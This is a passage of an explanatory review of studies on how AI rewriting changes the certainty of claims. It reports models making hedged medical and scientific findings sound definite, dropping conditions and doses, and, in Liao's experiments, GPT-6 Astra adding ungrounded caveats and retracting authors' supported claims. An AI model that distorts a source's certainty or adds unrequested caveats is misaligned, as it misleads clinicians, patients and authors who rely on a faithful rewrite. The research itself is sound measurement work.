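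The threshold matters even more. Counting only the pairs that the judge called "clearly" different lowers the rate for news rewriting from 44–75 per cent to 4.3–15.6 per cent, though four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Most of the changes in the table are therefore slight, and readers who cannot tell "linked to" from "might cause" may miss many of them. The stricter count tries to capture changes like the one from "I suspect the seal" to "replace the seal", which few readers would miss.

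One of the prompts may also have inflated the rates. For the scientific paraphrases, the researchers told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, an instruction that applied to hedges too. The prompt for paraphrasing single radiology sentences had no such instruction, and distortion was lower there. Someone who asks for a polish rarely wants every phrase replaced, so the scientific paraphrasing figures probably overstate the distortion from ordinary polishing.

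### Larger models and longer texts

The five models in the main test were mostly small and cheap. Belem and colleagues also tested some larger models from the same families on the tasks that had produced the most distortion. The figures below are percentages of the scientific sentences that the models rewrote as news.

| Model | Changed | Made more certain | Made less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3 | 23.2 | 21.1 |
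| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 48.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 |

The larger Claude model did clearly better than the smaller one, and the larger Gemini model did slightly better than its smaller counterpart. GPT-5.4 changed about as many sentences as GPT-5.4 nano, but it weakened twice as many as it strengthened, so its rewriting did not generally make text more confident on this task. On radiology paraphrases, the larger models still changed between 19 and 27 per cent of sentences.

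The five original models also paraphrased or summarised whole documents, which are closer to a manual page than single sentences are. In 500 abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25 per cent of the claims, and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In 800 full radiology findings, the share of claims changed was only 2 to 5 per cent. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from single sentences, because the judge had to find the matching claims before comparing them, and the researchers have not checked that step against human readers.

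### Asking the model to preserve certainty

Belem and colleagues tested whether instructions could reduce distortion on the scientific tasks. They added three, one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to make things up, and to preserve the original's degree of certainty. Averaged across the models, all three together reduced distortion from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent for news.

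Only the instruction about certainty removed most of the models' tendency to strengthen claims. With it, they weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them, but about 40 per cent of the rewrites still sounded either more certain or less certain than their sources. An organisation that checked only whether its manuals had become more certain on average would conclude that the instruction had worked, because increases and decreases would largely cancel out.

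Distortion rose, mostly towards greater certainty, when the researchers made the output less random by setting the models to always choose the most likely next word.

### Summaries that widen a finding

A rewritten sentence can keep its hedge but lose the condition that limits where it applies. If the manual had read "wait about ten minutes, usually", it would have kept the technician's doubt, but the advice would still have covered all the pumps instead of only the older ones.

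Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, studied this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They marked a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without saying how many ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then checked whether the summary had a generalised conclusion where the original did not.

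In one case, the original paper reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". It still named the patient group but omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the broadened claims often contained words such as "suggests" or "may", so counting hedges would not have identified them.

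Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one, first when the researchers asked only for a summary and then when they added a warning not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
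| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report their main results as odds ratios, which make the differences look larger than these counts do. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. The odds of generalising were 20 to 80, or 0.25, for the abstracts. For Llama's summaries under the plain request, they were 89 to 11, or about 8.1, which is 32 times as high. After adjusting for the other conditions, the researchers put the odds ratio at 39 for Llama and 9 for ChatGPT-4o. By the counts, Llama's summaries generalised about four and a half times as often as the abstracts, not 39 times.

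The human comparison used the 100 full articles, each of which had a summary by an expert in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee point out that this comparison is demanding, because specialists writing for other specialists have less reason to exaggerate than university press officers do. The gap would probably have been smaller if they had compared the models with the press officers in Sumner's study.

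They found no significant difference from the abstracts for any Claude model, and recommend Claude for this work. The evidence for the newest Claude model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is thin. It generalised in 40 of 100 summaries, twice as often as the abstracts did. ChatGPT-4.5 did so in 41, which was enough to reach statistical significance, and they list it among the models that overgeneralise.

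The definition is also strict. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as widening a claim, though many readers would not notice the difference. The researchers measured faithfulness to the source, not whether the wider claim was true, and the present tense may be justified when a treatment is well supported.

The reason the warning about inaccuracies backfired is unknown. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that it worked like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. Belem's instruction about certainty did help, at least on average. This may be because it named the quality to preserve, while the warning asked only for accuracy, and "TADV is a safe and effective treatment" could reasonably count as accurate. But the two teams used different models and tasks, so the wording may not explain the difference.

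### Possible diagnoses that became definite

Clinical notes are a harder test because one document may contain a dozen claims held with different degrees of confidence. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 hospital documents and marked 9,184 places where a phrase such as "possible", "likely" or "no evidence of" qualified a condition. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b (an OpenAI model that anyone can download) each summarized the documents for the next clinician and rewrote them in plain language for the patient.

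The models left out about half of the conditions, and Claude left out two thirds of them in its versions for patients. Of the conditions that remained, only 34 to 46 per cent kept their original level of certainty. Between 38 and 45 per cent lost their qualifying phrase and became definite statements, while about 2 per cent became more hedged.

When the researchers told the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain, the share that kept their original level of uncertainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, reaching 62.5 per cent in the best case. The instruction helped more with summaries for clinicians than with versions for patients, who are least able to notice that a doubt is missing.

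Gemini dropped writers' doubts even though it could usually identify them. When Du and colleagues showed it a sentence and asked how certain the writer was, it chose the correct level out of five 78 per cent of the time. The usual automatic check, a score for how similar two texts are in meaning, would not have caught the problem. The researchers found that this score was around 82 per cent under every condition, with or without the extra instruction.

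The figure of about two in five probably overestimates how often doubt was lost. More than a third of the marked phrases were firm denials such as "no" or "denies", which express no doubt. The researchers also identified hedges in the sources from a fixed list of about 90 phrases. If they used the same list on the rewrites, they could have counted "we are not sure whether" as a definite statement, and such wording is common in patient versions. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked a sample of the source markings and judged 82 per cent correct. The direction of the error, towards certainty, is more convincing than its size, because definite statements outnumbered added hedges by about 20 to 1.

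### Why models might strengthen claims

One possible cause is that models cut hedges and conditions to shorten the text. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But even among rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models made 45 to 55 per cent of the news versions more certain. In the hospital documents, the summaries kept the original level of certainty more often than the patient versions did, even though a summary is supposed to condense.

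Imitation of a genre explains more of the pattern. All five of Belem's models distorted more when they wrote as journalists than when they paraphrased. Claude and Gemini adopted stock phrases of science news, such as "Scientists have discovered", and dropped the hedges. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "We find" and distorted least. Radiologists, by contrast, have settled conventions for grading doubt, and clinicians expect to see them in a handover summary. The models may also have learned to exaggerate from people. Belem and colleagues' judge detected a change in certainty in 23.9 per cent of the news stories that human journalists wrote about the same findings. This is lower than any model's rate for news, though the journalists worked from different material and under different instructions.

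If genre is the main cause, the technician's note is at risk because it is being turned into a manual page, which is written as commands. The same model might keep "I suspect" if asked for a message to a colleague. None of these studies tested that comparison on workplace advice.

Training may also reward confidence. Companies ask people to compare a model's answers and then train it to give the kind those people prefer. According to Belem and colleagues, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Kaitlyn Zhou and others, 2024) found that models come to favour confident wording after this training, and that the human preference data penalise expressions of doubt. Zhou's group studied answers to questions, so the finding may not apply to rewriting. Preference training cannot push every model the same way, since GPT-5.4 weakened more news sentences than it strengthened and Llama did the same with radiology.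 Peters and Chin-Yee found that ChatGPT-4.5, while still an unfinished preview, generalised less than other recent models, which could be further evidence that training matters. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a finished product, did equally well.

Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen the claims they agree with. They had the models rate their agreement with each scientific finding, but found no meaningful link between the ratings and the changes the models had made. This does not rule out the overshadowing that Collins and Thorne describe, in which familiar text overrides a small departure from it, because a model can replace an unusual sentence with a common one regardless of whether it agrees with the claim. Belem's group suggest a similar explanation for why radiology was less affected. A general scientific claim may have appeared many times in a model's training data, while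 a description of one particular patient's chest may never have appeared.

### How far the rates apply to the newest models

Most of these rates come from models that their makers have since replaced. Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025, and Belem and colleagues ran theirs between March and May 2026. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in October, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT.

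When asked only to polish, none of the twelve models in Liao's study added doubts that the paragraph did not support, although some did when the request mentioned peer review. Six of the models, including the two newest, also polished the paragraphs under three differently worded requests, and weakened between 3 and 11 per cent of the original claims. Those figures are low compared with Belem's, but Liao's main measures count added doubts and weakened claims, so a model could score well on both while turning "suggests" into "shows".

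The best current models probably distort less than the small ones in Belem's main test, judging by the improvement from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4's results suggest that any remaining distortion may not make claims more certain. The older rates may still be a fair guide for bulk work, because a company with ten thousand maintenance notes to rewrite has a strong incentive to use a small, cheap model.

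## Experiments in which AI rewriting adds caveats or weakens the author's position

Most of the models in Belem's study made claims sound more certain. In other experiments, models added doubts the author never expressed or withdrew claims the author had made. How often this happens depends heavily on the request, as the polishing results of Liao and colleagues suggested.

### Caveats with nothing behind them

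Liao's 77 paragraphs came from 20 peer-reviewed papers. For each revision, the model received only the paragraph, a sentence identifying its place in the paper, and a request to revise it "so that it holds up under peer review".

The researchers counted as faults only what they call ungrounded qualifications, sentences that limit or question a claim without support in the material the model had. Such a sentence may say that the results do not establish something, add a limitation that is not in the source, or confine a claim to "the evaluated settings" without naming them. A limit that the original authors stated is grounded. For example, keeping "on the older pumps" from the technician's note would repeat a grounded limit, but adding "results may differ at other sites" would be an ungrounded qualification.

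Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, classified the sentences and tracked what happened to each of the authors' 482 claims. In a test with planted sentences, it recognised 97 per cent of the ungrounded qualifications and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the ordinary claims and genuine limitations. A claim counted as softened if the rewrite made it more tentative or restricted it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the rewrite said it did not hold or nobody had shown it.

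| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened (%) | Claims retracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 38 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17 | 1.0 |

GPT-6 Astra wrote about one ungrounded qualification per 100 words, compared with one per 2,500 in the originals. It retracted at least one claim in about 40 per cent of the paragraphs that analysed results. One paper concluded that its method for reducing messages between AI agents was "a general model", but GPT-6 Astra wrote that the findings "do not establish general applicability".

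OpenAI's models became more defensive with successive versions. Liao's team ran GPT-5.1 and all later models at the same high reasoning effort, so that setting cannot explain why defensiveness rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra. Training may be the cause, but the researchers could not observe it.

### Requests that trigger added caveats

The researchers then tried different requests on the same paragraphs. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra handled the authors' claims. These prompts also told the model not to add results, numbers or citations, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

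| Request | Softened (%) | Retracted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Polish it | 9 | 0.2 |
| Maximise the chances of acceptance | 20 | 0.8 |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33 | 6.0 |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33 | 9.5 |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31 | 6.6 |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31 | 3.1 |

A request to get the paper accepted had much less effect than a request to answer a reviewer's concerns about the same submission. But the request for accuracy, which did not mention reviewers, led to about as many retractions as the request to hold up under review, so criticism is not the only cause of retractions. Claude Opus 5.5 also added qualifications when asked to address a reviewer's concerns, but it retracted only 1.1 per cent of the claims.

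The effect was much stronger when the model first wrote the criticism itself. In one experiment, each model listed a paragraph's weaknesses as a reviewer would, revised the paragraph to address them, and repeated the process twice. After one round, three recent GPT models had retracted between 11 and 25 per cent of the authors' claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2 per cent. By the third round, the paragraphs were two to three times their original length, and Claude had begun adding outside material, including citations to work published after the paper. Three rounds of polishing alone produced almost no retractions or ungrounded qualifications.

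Nobody has run this comparison on workplace guidance. When a manager asks a model to "check this for accuracy" or "make sure an auditor can't fault it," the request is closer to Liao's review prompts than to polishing, so the result may also be more defensive. The model would have no access to the pump, just as Liao's models had no access to the rest of the paper.

### Whether the caution was justified

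A retraction may be an improvement, because authors exaggerate. To test this, two doctoral students read the full papers and independently judged 58 claims from GPT-6 Astra's rewrites. The coding model had marked most of these claims as retracted. The students did not know which model had written the rewrites or what it had been asked to do.

The students agreed that 18 of the changes were retractions. They both considered 13 of these justified and one unnecessary, and disagreed or were undecided about the rest. None of the 18 withdrew a claim that both students thought the paper supported. Eight withdrew claims that the students found overstated or contradicted, and another eight withdrew explanations of why a result occurred, which the results could neither confirm nor refute. Although the model was given only one paragraph, it often identified a claim that went further than the evidence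 in the whole paper.

GPT-6 Astra also made mistakes because it was given only one paragraph. One paper said that the lay summaries in eLife, a biology journal, simplified their articles more than other summaries did. The model replaced this claim with "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". The paper's readability scores, which the model was not given, supported the original claim.

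The students also judged 60 ungrounded qualifications, 36 written by GPT-6 Astra and the other 24 by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 of the 60 were redundant, 16 were justified and three were wrong. The redundant ones told a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already hedged the claim.

The rate of 7.9 per cent may be too high, because the students were stricter than the coding model about what counts as a retraction. The model marked 46 of the 58 changes as retractions, but only 28 were called retractions by at least one student. Two other coding models found more retractions than the first, so the uncertainty is mainly about the line between weakening a claim and retracting it. All the coders still attributed the most retractions to GPT-6 Astra.

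### AI reviewers approve and human readers struggle

Liao's team had two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, review the paragraphs and score them from 1 to 10. GPT-6 Astra's rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns scored 1.22 points higher overall than its polished versions, even though the reviews sometimes described these rewrites as too cautious.

The two versions differed in other ways too, so the researchers had another model remove only the ungrounded qualifications. Across 144 rewrites by four models, this lowered the overall score by 0.82 points. The score fell by 0.41 points where the cuts were smallest and 1.24 where they were largest, so some of the drop may reflect the loss of other content. Even so, AI reviewers seem to reward these qualifications, although most of the ones the students checked were redundant.

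Four doctoral students in computer science read 20 paragraphs by GPT-6 Astra, each seeing half in the polished version and half in the defensive one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the defensive versions harder to read (5.05 for ease of reading, against 5.75 for the polished ones) and said they took more effort (3.60 against 2.55). The writer also seemed less certain in the defensive versions (3.38 out of 5, against 4.35), which is an improvement where a claim had been overstated. The readers answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions were too easy to show whether the caveats had made anything harder to understand. Four readers are also too few to represent readers in general.

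Real peer reviews suggest that AI reviewers give less weight to clarity than human reviewers do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared about 18,000 reviews of some 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that a detection program had classed as AI-written. The human reviewers were 58 per cent more likely to name poor clarity as a weakness, and the AI reviews were 136 per cent more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work. The AI reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 out of 10 against 4.13. (The abstract reports a gap of a full point, which these averages do not support.) Models wrote the AI reviews almost entirely, so the comparison does not show how AI editing changes a text. But if an organisation uses one model to write guidance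 and another to approve it, the approving model may favour caveats that make the text harder for people to read.

### Essays that stopped taking sides

A text can also lose its writer's position without gaining any hedges. Abdulhai's team asked 100 American native English speakers to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini and had the other 45 write alone. GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued that money leads to happiness, argued that it doesn't, or took neither side. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among those who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if three in ten essays had been neutral without AI, about five in ten would have been neutral with heavy use.

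Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Twenty-eight of the 55 wrote most of the essay themselves, and 12 of those refused to use the model at all. The increase applies to the remaining 27, who may have let the model write because they had no strong opinion. They also had it generate much of the text, so there was often no finished argument for it to weaken. They rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the unaided writers rated theirs, but they were about equally satisfied with the result. An expert who lets a model draft a procedure might be just as satisfied with a draft that omits her judgment.

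In its other experiment, Abdulhai's team used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021 and revised after receiving an expert's comments. The team gave the original drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku with requests ranging from grammar correction to expansion. To compare the models' revisions with the students' own, the team converted each essay into numbers that represent its meaning and plotted them on a map. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

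In an edit that the paper labels a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed both a student's conclusion and the reason for it. The student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku removed "perhaps", which made the conclusion firmer, but it also made two changes that a count of hedges would not record. It added a condition, that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". It also reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which no longer supported the conclusion.

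The paper concludes that even requests for grammar edits significantly change an essay's meaning, but its prompts weaken that claim. In the main analysis, the models also received the expert's comments on the student's claims, evidence and reasoning, which gave them reason to change more than grammar. With those comments, a grammar request moved the essays by 0.033 on the map for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Without them, the distances were 0.012 and 0.013. The request for "minimal" edits told the models to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. On another version of the map, again without the comments, that request moved the essays five to nine times as far as the grammar request did. An organisation that wants only the grammar corrected should therefore ask for that alone, without attaching other advice.

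The heavy users' essays became more neutral, while the edits to the students' essays tended to favour self-driving cars, so the models did not consistently make the essays more cautious.

### What a similarity score measures

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is more reassuring about meaning. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish or rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 summaries of computer science papers, all older than ChatGPT. Rewriting generally made the texts more alike in complexity, measured by features such as the variety of words and the distance between grammatically linked words. Where the change was statistically significant, variation fell by 21 to 50 per cent. But 87 per cent of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence*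 (2026), the press release for the journal version, this suggests that the models largely kept the original meaning.

To calculate a similarity score, a program first has a language model turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers based on how people use its words. These numbers can be pictured as an arrow, and the usual score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

> similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

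Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for how much a text is about pumps, how much it is about pressure, and how much doubt it expresses. The technician's note might be (9, 9, 3) and the manual's version (9, 9, 1). The doubt has fallen by two thirds, but the similarity score is 0.99 because the two larger numbers are the same in both texts. Real embeddings have many more numbers, and no single one stands for doubt, but changing a qualifier still has little effect on the score, especially in a long text.

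Similarity scores can also miss contradictions. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used a popular embedding model to compare "Global warming is real" with other sentences. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, higher than "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which scored 0.78. Embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, and people use "real" and "hoax" in very similar sentences. In tests by Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, a sentence still scored 0.96 against the original after a two-word change to a hedge, and 0.98 after it was negated. Embedding models differ, so these scores are not strictly comparable with Sourati's, but both of these changes would have passed a threshold of 0.95.

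Other methods have similar problems. *Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (2026) found that averaging the numbers for the individual words in a sentence hardly distinguishes replacing a word with a synonym from replacing it with a random word. *MindCopilot* (2026) shows that some older scores, which count the words two texts share, barely distinguish a method described as "competitive" from one described as "state-of-the-art".

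Truong's team partly fixed the problem by retraining the embedding model on sentences paired with hedged and negated versions. The score for "hoax" fell to 0.39, and the score for "no doubt" rose to 0.85. But the training taught the model to treat a hedged sentence, such as "I will probably go to school", as close in meaning to the plain one, "I will go to school". The retrained model is better at detecting contradictions, but it may still fail to detect a deleted "probably".

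Sourati's scores therefore show that the rewrites were about the same things as the originals, but not that they kept the originals' conditions and doubts. Four members of the research team also compared 20 pairs of Reddit stories and gave them an average rating of 2.97 out of 3. But the top rating allowed minor differences, and fiction has few of the conditions that a procedure needs.

Abdulhai's team also used embeddings and concluded that models change meaning substantially. The two teams' conclusions differ partly because Sourati's team measured how close each rewrite was to its original, while Abdulhai's tested whether models' edits moved a text further than a person's would. Embeddings also respond to style, so some of the change Abdulhai's team measured may come from more formal writing rather than a changed argument. Neither measure can replace checking each condition and doubt in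 the original against the rewrite.

### When a caveat is informative

A caveat helps a reader only if it marks a real limit. The technician hedges about the seal but not about every step, so a newcomer knows which parts of her advice to double-check. If an editor added "depending on conditions" to every line, the newcomer could no longer tell where the technician had doubts.

In one of Liao's examples, general caution replaced specific information. The original text stated that 30 to 50 per cent of the summaries in a type of dataset contained unsupported facts. GPT-6 Astra's rewrite dropped the figure and added four statements about what the evidence did not show. Those statements could not replace the percentage, which would have helped a reader decide whether to use such data.

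General caveats might also make readers miss a specific one that survives the edit, so that someone who has skipped three empty warnings also skips "longer if the line has been opened". This is an inference that none of these studies tested. It is plausible because Liao's readers found defensive paragraphs more tiring, but their comprehension questions did not cover a specific limit placed among generic ones. A general warning could also help, for example by prompting a newcomer to phone someone before replacing a seal.

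## Expert comparisons of guidance before and after AI editing

Someone who knows the work has to read both versions to find out whether a rewrite has dropped an important condition. Few researchers have arranged such comparisons, and the most thorough one is about injections in British hospitals.

### Twenty drug guides rewritten by GPT-4

Britain's National Health Service provides the Injectable Medicines Guide, an online reference mainly for nurses. Each entry explains how to prepare and give one drug, including how to dilute it, how long it keeps, what to flush the line with and which side effects to expect. Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026), in *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, had GPT-4 revise 20 of these entries to make them clearer without changing their content. Their prompts drew on the guide's writing advice for its human authors. When they first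 included that advice in detail, the model overgeneralised it and left out information, so they revised the prompts over several rounds.

Three intensive care pharmacists then independently compared the entries without knowing which version was which. They looked for omissions, additions and changes of meaning that would matter in practice. The table shows how many of the 153 subsections had each problem, and how many pharmacists noticed it.

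| Problem | Seen by one | Seen by two | Seen by all three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 14 | 8 | 8 | 30 (20%) |
| Addition | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 (5%) |
| Changed meaning | 16 | 2 | 0 | 18 (12%) |

A subsection could have more than one problem, so between 30 and 55 of the 153 subsections were affected. Only two of the 20 entries, levetiracetam and paracetamol, had no problems marked.

GPT-4 occasionally dropped everything in a subsection, such as the advice on what to do if the drug leaks into the surrounding tissue. Elsewhere it lost one detail, such as the information for one of several doses. It changed "hypotension" (low blood pressure) to "hypertension" (high blood pressure), and "mg/mL", a concentration, to "mg", an amount. Some changes affected tone. The new wording could imply that a side effect was probable when the original had called it possible, the kind of shift Belem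 and colleagues measured. It could also soften a safety warning.

One of the most common omissions was the researchers' fault. They had misread the earlier writing advice and told GPT-4 to "remove information about the size of the bags". The volume of an infusion bag matters when a nurse dilutes a drug, and six of the pharmacists' 12 comments on omissions from the dilution subsections were about this. The 20 per cent figure therefore overstates how often GPT-4 left things out on its own, though Jones and colleagues do not give a corrected one.

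### What the similarity scores missed

Jones and colleagues also calculated a BERT score for each entry. This metric uses embeddings to match the words of two texts instead of comparing the texts as wholes. The scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. The researchers cite an average of about 0.82 for two professional translations of the same sentences, so by this measure the rewrites were very close to the originals.

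The scores did not distinguish the bad entries from the good ones. The pharmacists' objections were concentrated in the entries for amiodarone, amoxicillin, furosemide and propofol. The amiodarone entry scored 0.95, near the top of the range, while the faultless levetiracetam entry scored 0.92. A hospital that approved only rewrites scoring above 0.94 would have accepted the amiodarone entry and held back the levetiracetam one.

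The team had also told GPT-4 in the prompt to keep the similarity score above 0.9. A language model cannot calculate this score while it writes, but they hoped the instruction would keep its edits close to the source. Three entries still fell below the limit. The researchers now recommend using a separate program to calculate the score and reject drafts that fail, though in this set it would still have passed the amiodarone entry.

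### How much a single reviewer would have caught

The pharmacists' agreement was high, at 0.87 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect, mostly because there were many subsections in which none of them saw anything wrong. They often disagreed when there was a problem to find. Of the 55 problems in the table, 36 (65 per cent) were each reported by only one of the three pharmacists.

The three pharmacists made 82 reports of the 55 problems, or about 27 each, so a hospital that asked only one pharmacist to check the edits would have learned of about half the problems on average. None of the changed meanings was reported by all three, so at least one pharmacist who was looking for such errors apparently missed the switch from hypotension to hypertension.

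Some of the 36 may have been false alarms, or differences of opinion about what matters in practice. Jones and colleagues do not report a final ruling on them. Whether softening a warning changes its meaning is partly a matter of judgment, so a reviewer who accepts the softer version isn't necessarily careless.

Reviewers of texts for patients also disagreed. *Who Reviews the Rewrite?* (Dave, 2026), a letter to a medical journal, discusses an evaluation of German health information that several models had simplified. Three reviewers looked for statements that were false or taken out of context, and they agreed only weakly (0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their backgrounds were in medical informatics rather than in the diseases concerned. Dave points out that the texts may have been ambiguous or the reviewers unevenly qualified, and that the figure cannot distinguish between these explanations.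 The pharmacists specialized in the drugs they were reading about and still noticed different things, so expertise would probably not have removed all the disagreement.

### How much clearer the guides became

Jones and colleagues measured clarity with the SMOG grade, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, so lower grades mean easier texts. They compared the GPT-4 versions with those that the guide's own authors had revised by 2024, following the same advice. For two other drugs, they had a version that an earlier project had improved by user testing, in which people try to find and understand information in the text and an editor fixes the parts they struggle with.

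| Entries | Original | GPT-4 | Revised by authors | User-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 drugs, average | 12.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 | – |
| Aminophylline | 11.7 | 11.8 | – | 11.0 |
| Voriconazole | 11.9 | 10.9 | – | 10.6 |

By one readability formula, GPT-4's edits lowered the reading level by about a third of a school grade. The authors' own edits lowered it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither set of edits significantly changed the Flesch-Kincaid grade. User testing produced better scores than GPT-4 for both drugs on both formulas.

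The pharmacists were more positive about the model's version. In 26 of their 60 overall ratings they found it easier to understand, in 11 they preferred the original, and in 23 they saw no difference. They liked the concise wording and bullet points, but noticed that the text was sometimes shorter because it left information out, which makes the improvement hard to assess. A dilution instruction is easier to read without the bag volume, but a nurse then has to look up the volume to follow it.

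The pharmacists checked GPT-4's versions for lost content but not the human authors' versions, so nobody knows how often those authors dropped a dose or softened a warning while making the same improvements. The 20 per cent figure therefore shows that GPT-4's edits need checking, but not that a person's edits would need less checking.

### How far the result applies to newer models

GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and soon after the study the journal published a comment on the model's age. The comment, Nelson and Wright's *Beyond GPT-4* (2026), describes the study as a careful evaluation of one model at one moment and notes that the same model did both the editing and the quality control in one pass. In newer systems, one model can edit and another can look for missing content, and ordinary software can confirm that every drug name, unit and section is still there. A program that compared units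 would have caught the change from "mg/mL" to "mg".

The comment gives reasons to expect improvement but includes no test of it. The expectation is reasonable, since the larger Claude and Gemini models did better than the smaller ones in the experiments by Belem and colleagues. Errors like "hypertension" have probably become rare. Changes such as "possible" to "probable" are harder to rule out, because a program that checks units would not detect them.

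Nelson and Wright call the medicines guide a favourable case, because its instructions are definite and a reviewer can tell whether one is missing. They also call it the hardest version of the problem, because professional editors had already polished the text and left little to improve. Both descriptions can be true. A model might add far more clarity to a hospital's own hurriedly written guideline, but that guideline may also contain more hedges, gaps and half-explained exceptions, and a reviewer would have no clean original to check the rewrite against. The pump technician's note is much closer to the hospital's guideline than to the national guide.

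They also note that nurses, the guide's main readers, may care more about finding an instruction quickly than about the pharmacological completeness that a pharmacist looks for. A cut that a pharmacist counts as an omission could be an improvement for nurses, and only a test with nurses would show whether it is.

### Weak recommendations in a firm voice

Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, tested a much newer model, GPT-5.2, on answering questions about guidelines rather than editing them. They took 59 recommendations from four European guidelines on bowel cancer surveillance, inherited risk and the removal of growths from the bowel. For each one, they wrote a short imaginary case and asked the model what current guidelines would advise.

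The guideline panels had used GRADE to label each recommendation's strength and the certainty of its evidence. Three specialists judged whether each answer matched the recommendation's content and whether its wording matched those labels. An answer that told the doctor what they "should" or "must" do failed on wording if the panel's recommendation was weak.

| Recommendations | Content matched | Certainty matched |
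|---|---|---|
| All 59 | 54 (91.5%) | 44 (74.6%) |
| Strong (44) | 40 (90.9%) | 38 (86.4%) |
| Weak (15) | 14 (93.3%) | 5 (33.3%) |
| High or moderate evidence (41) | 38 (92.7%) | 37 (90.2%) |
| Low evidence (18) | 16 (88.9%) | 8 (44.4%) |

(The certainty counts for strong and weak recommendations add up to 43, and those for the two levels of evidence to 45, so at least one answer is in the wrong place. The gap between 86 and 33 per cent is too large for that to matter.)

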